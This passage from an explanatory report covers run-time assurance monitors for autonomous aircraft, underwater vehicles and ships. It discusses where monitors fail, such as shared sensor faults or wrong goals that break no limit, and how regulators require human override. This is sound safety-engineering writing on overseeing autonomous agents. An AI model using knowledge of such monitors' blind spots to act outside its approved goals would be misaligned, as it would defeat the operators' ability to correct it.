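The small g overshoots show that a system with a formal guarantee can still have a sim-to-real gap. In the model, the aircraft's response to a command was a simple delay that never overshoots, but the real response was more complicated. Singletary and colleagues could have prevented the overshoots by lowering the command limit slightly or using a better model. The model also left out wind, just as the ideal AUV simulator left out the current.

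#### Learned controllers

In April 2024, the US defence research agency DARPA announced that learned controllers had flown the X-62A in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. Safety pilots were on board as the last safeguard but, according to DARPA, never had to take over. In the Guardrails tests, by contrast, an automatic system supervised a person.

In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network flew a simulated X-62A, using a detailed model built from flight-test data, while a safety system enforced limits automatically. The safety system prevented violations after the researchers had adjusted its settings. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues tested a similar combination on physical drones in place of spacecraft.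 A neural network carried out the inspection while their system enforced limits on position and speed.

The guarantee does not depend on who gives the commands, so in theory results with a human pilot carry over to a learned controller. But a learned controller might give commands that no pilot would try, such as reversing a command many times a second. These could expose the same kind of modelling error as the g overshoots did, so engineers would need to test them separately.

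#### Drones and gliders

An earlier version of Guardrails stopped a quadrotor flying at more than 100 kilometres an hour before it crossed a geofence. At sea, the GALE gliders had a related safety rule, but it acted only after a glider had surfaced outside its safety area, whereas run-time assurance is supposed to act before the vehicle crosses a limit. Such a rule can still protect a glider if the safety area ends far enough from the real danger. The margin must cover at least the glider's drift between surfacings.

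### When the monitor shares the faulty sensor

If the monitor and the planner use the same position estimate, a 5-metre error in it affects both, and a second copy of the monitor would not help. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that redundant systems remain vulnerable to shared faults, and that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces this problem. For example, an AUV's planner could use the position estimate while its monitor uses sonar to measure the distance to the wall directly.

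The benefit of a second sensor depends on how often both fail for the same reason. If each gives a dangerously wrong reading in 1% of approaches and their failures are independent, both are wrong in 0.01%. If a tenth of each sensor's failures have a shared cause, such as a cloud of bubbles that disturbs two sonars, both are wrong in about 0.11%. This is still better than one sensor, but more than ten times the rate for independent failures.

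Engineers also have to decide what the monitor should do when its sensors disagree. Near a wall, an AUV's monitor can use the shorter distance reading, though this causes some unnecessary stops. That rule would not have been enough for ispace's first lunar lander, because descending too fast and too slowly were both dangerous. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a trusted component, the input manager, that checks data for consistency before the monitor uses it. Like the lander's filter, the input manager can reject a correct reading.

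A slowly growing position error causes no sudden disagreement to detect, so engineers can allow for it by widening the margin over time. If the estimate can drift by 10 metres an hour, the monitor adds 10 metres to the margin for each hour since the last satellite fix. Eventually the AUV cannot work near the wall until it surfaces for a new fix.

The computer can also be a shared point of failure. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the operating system crashes and stops the monitor or the backup, the guarantee is lost. Running the monitor and backup on a separate processor, as on Earth Observing-1, reduces the risk.

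### When stopping or surfacing is dangerous

An AUV has no fallback that is safe everywhere, and neither did the Cruise taxi. Engineers therefore have to specify the conditions in which each fallback manoeuvre is safe as part of designing it.

| Fallback for an AUV | Where it is suitable | Where it may be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the propeller | Open water with a weak current | Near a wall or in a shipping lane |
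| Circle at constant depth | A surface vessel is passing overhead | The battery is low or depth control is failing |
| Turn back along the last track | There is an obstacle ahead | The position estimate has drifted or a vessel is following |
| Surface | The AUV needs a position fix or new orders | There is ice or a vessel above |

The monitor can calculate h_I separately for each of these manoeuvres. The AUV is in the safe set as long as at least one manoeuvre gives a value of zero or more, and the monitor has to start that manoeuvre before its value falls below zero. Having several fallbacks offers less protection if one fault can disable them all. A nearly empty battery rules out both circling and turning back, just as one fault defeated both emergency measures on Tethys.

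An AUV beneath a busy channel with a strong current may have no safe fallback, whether it surfaces, drifts or holds its position. For such cases, Nagarajan and colleagues apply a coverage test, which requires every condition in which the complex controller may operate to have a monitor that can detect the controller's misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, the developers must supply it or prohibit operation in that condition. The prohibition should also go into the planner's model, or the agent will keep choosing routes through the channel and the monitor will keep turning it back.

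A goal-driven agent can also misinterpret a takeover. Suppose the agent orders the AUV forwards and the backup turns it round. The agent detects a discrepancy between the vehicle's expected and actual positions. If its event model does not include takeovers, it may attribute the discrepancy to a current or a steering fault and adopt a goal to deal with a problem that does not exist. Designers can prevent this by having the monitor report each takeover to the agent, along with the limit involved.

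### When a goal is wrong but breaks no limit

The monitor will not intervene when the agent makes a mistake that leaves the vehicle physically safe. For example, an AUV that mistakes a whale's clicks for a ping and abandons its survey may stay far from every wall, vessel and depth limit. The agent could also survey the wrong region or return several hours early without triggering the monitor.

Engineers can respond by placing a second monitor between the goal reasoner and the planner. Nagarajan and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Schierman and colleagues that considered run-time assurance at several levels, from flight control up to mission planning for a whole fleet. At the level of goals, the untrusted part is the goal reasoner, the monitor checks each proposed goal against a list of conditions, and the backup is a default goal. For the mine-surveying AUV, the conditions might be these:

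- The goal belongs to a permitted type: survey, retreat, wait, report or return.
- Its destination lies inside the operating area and outside any shipping lane.
- The battery can cover the goal and a return to the launch point afterwards.
- A retreat requires two reports of a ping, not one.
- Retreats may take up no more than one hour of a four-hour mission.
- Dropping the emergency weight requires an operator's approval or a confirmed loss of depth control.

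These conditions are simple enough that engineers can prove the monitor applies them correctly without proving anything about how the agent chose the goal. Requiring two reports would prevent many needless retreats, as the earlier calculation for a hostile vessel suggests, but it would also delay every justified retreat by one listening period.

The time limit on retreats has a similar drawback. Once the agent has used its hour, designers can make it continue the survey whatever it detects. This limits the time lost to retreats to a quarter of the mission, but leaves the AUV in danger if the next ping is real. They can instead make it return to the launch point, which protects the vehicle but may leave the survey unfinished.

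Engineers can measure an AUV's stopping distance, which is determined by mechanics, but the operator has to judge how many retreats are reasonable based on their own priorities. Limits like this can exclude clearly unacceptable goals, but if surveying region A and surveying region B are both permitted, the monitor will accept either one even when only A matters.

### What approval rules ask for

Four sets of rules are relevant to vehicles of this kind, although none is specifically about goal-driven agents.

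| Rule | What it covers | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269-21 | Run-time assurance, mainly for uncrewed aircraft | Active since 2021; a voluntary standard |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles with functions that depend on complex sensing | Published in 2022; a voluntary standard |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the European Union | In force, but most of it is due to apply from 20 January 2027 |
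| IMO code for autonomous ships | Cargo ships with autonomous or remotely controlled functions | Non-mandatory since 1 July 2026 |

#### Aircraft and road vehicles

The aircraft standard, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), treats run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at the design stage. Developers derive requirements for the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, write them into the specification of the larger system, and then verify them. The appendices describe a machine-learning autopilot and a ground-collision avoidance system like the one that saved the student pilot.

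Nagarajan and colleagues, writing while this edition of the standard was in draft, explain that the trusted parts, including the monitor and backup, must meet the assurance level that the complex function would have needed. Developers can then use software that they could not certify by traditional methods, and can update it with fewer changes to the approval. A goal reasoner could qualify as a complex function, although the standard does not specifically address goals chosen during operation.

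ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a component failure. A camera may misread a scene, or the specification may omit a situation that occurs on the road. Developers classify scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. They must then reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Of the four rules, this one addresses unmodelled hazards most directly. It has no separate category for goals that a vehicle sets for itself, so a developer would have to treat goal choice as part of the vehicle's intended function.

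#### Machinery in the European Union

The Machinery Regulation mainly concerns land robots, because it excludes seagoing vessels and most means of transport by air and water. The older Machinery Directive applies until January 2027. Under the new regulation, if a machine has self-evolving behaviour and operates with varying levels of autonomy, its control system must not make it act outside its defined task and movement space. People must also be able to correct the machine at all times.

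This comes close to a limit on permitted goals. A warehouse robot that chooses which shelf to clear next would stay within its task, while one that decided to repair the shelf would not. Much depends on how the manufacturer defines the task. An inspector could check the robot's goals against "clear shelves", but "assist in the warehouse" would permit almost any goal.

#### Autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* states that the code aims to make these ships as safe as conventional ones. The US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms that the code took effect in July as a non-mandatory code. According to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026),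 the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

The text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), excludes warships and government ships on non-commercial service. It covers surface ships, so an AUV would not fall under it, but several of its provisions deal with the same problems:

- Each ship needs a defined operational envelope, which describes the conditions in which it can operate safely.
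- If the ship leaves this envelope, it should enter a predefined fallback state. Developers should be able to test the response and show that it does not make matters worse.
- Depending on the risk, more than one independent fallback should be available at any time.
- People must be able to override the navigation system immediately, by means that are independent of it.
- The ship should keep records for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct its automated decisions.

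Under the code, a navigation system should also not be able to use or modify a voyage plan until the ship's master has checked that it is correct and approved it. The master may be on shore if nobody is on board. The system can change course or speed to avoid a collision, but it should alert the master if conditions call for departing from the voyage plan.

A goal-driven agent on such a ship could therefore propose sheltering from a storm, as ARTUE did in the navy simulation, but the master would have to approve the new route. If the ship lost contact with its master, it might have to enter a fallback state, which is a change of goal that its designers prescribed in advance. An AUV usually cannot get approval under water, so before launch its operator would have to approve the permitted goals and the conditions for adopting each one.
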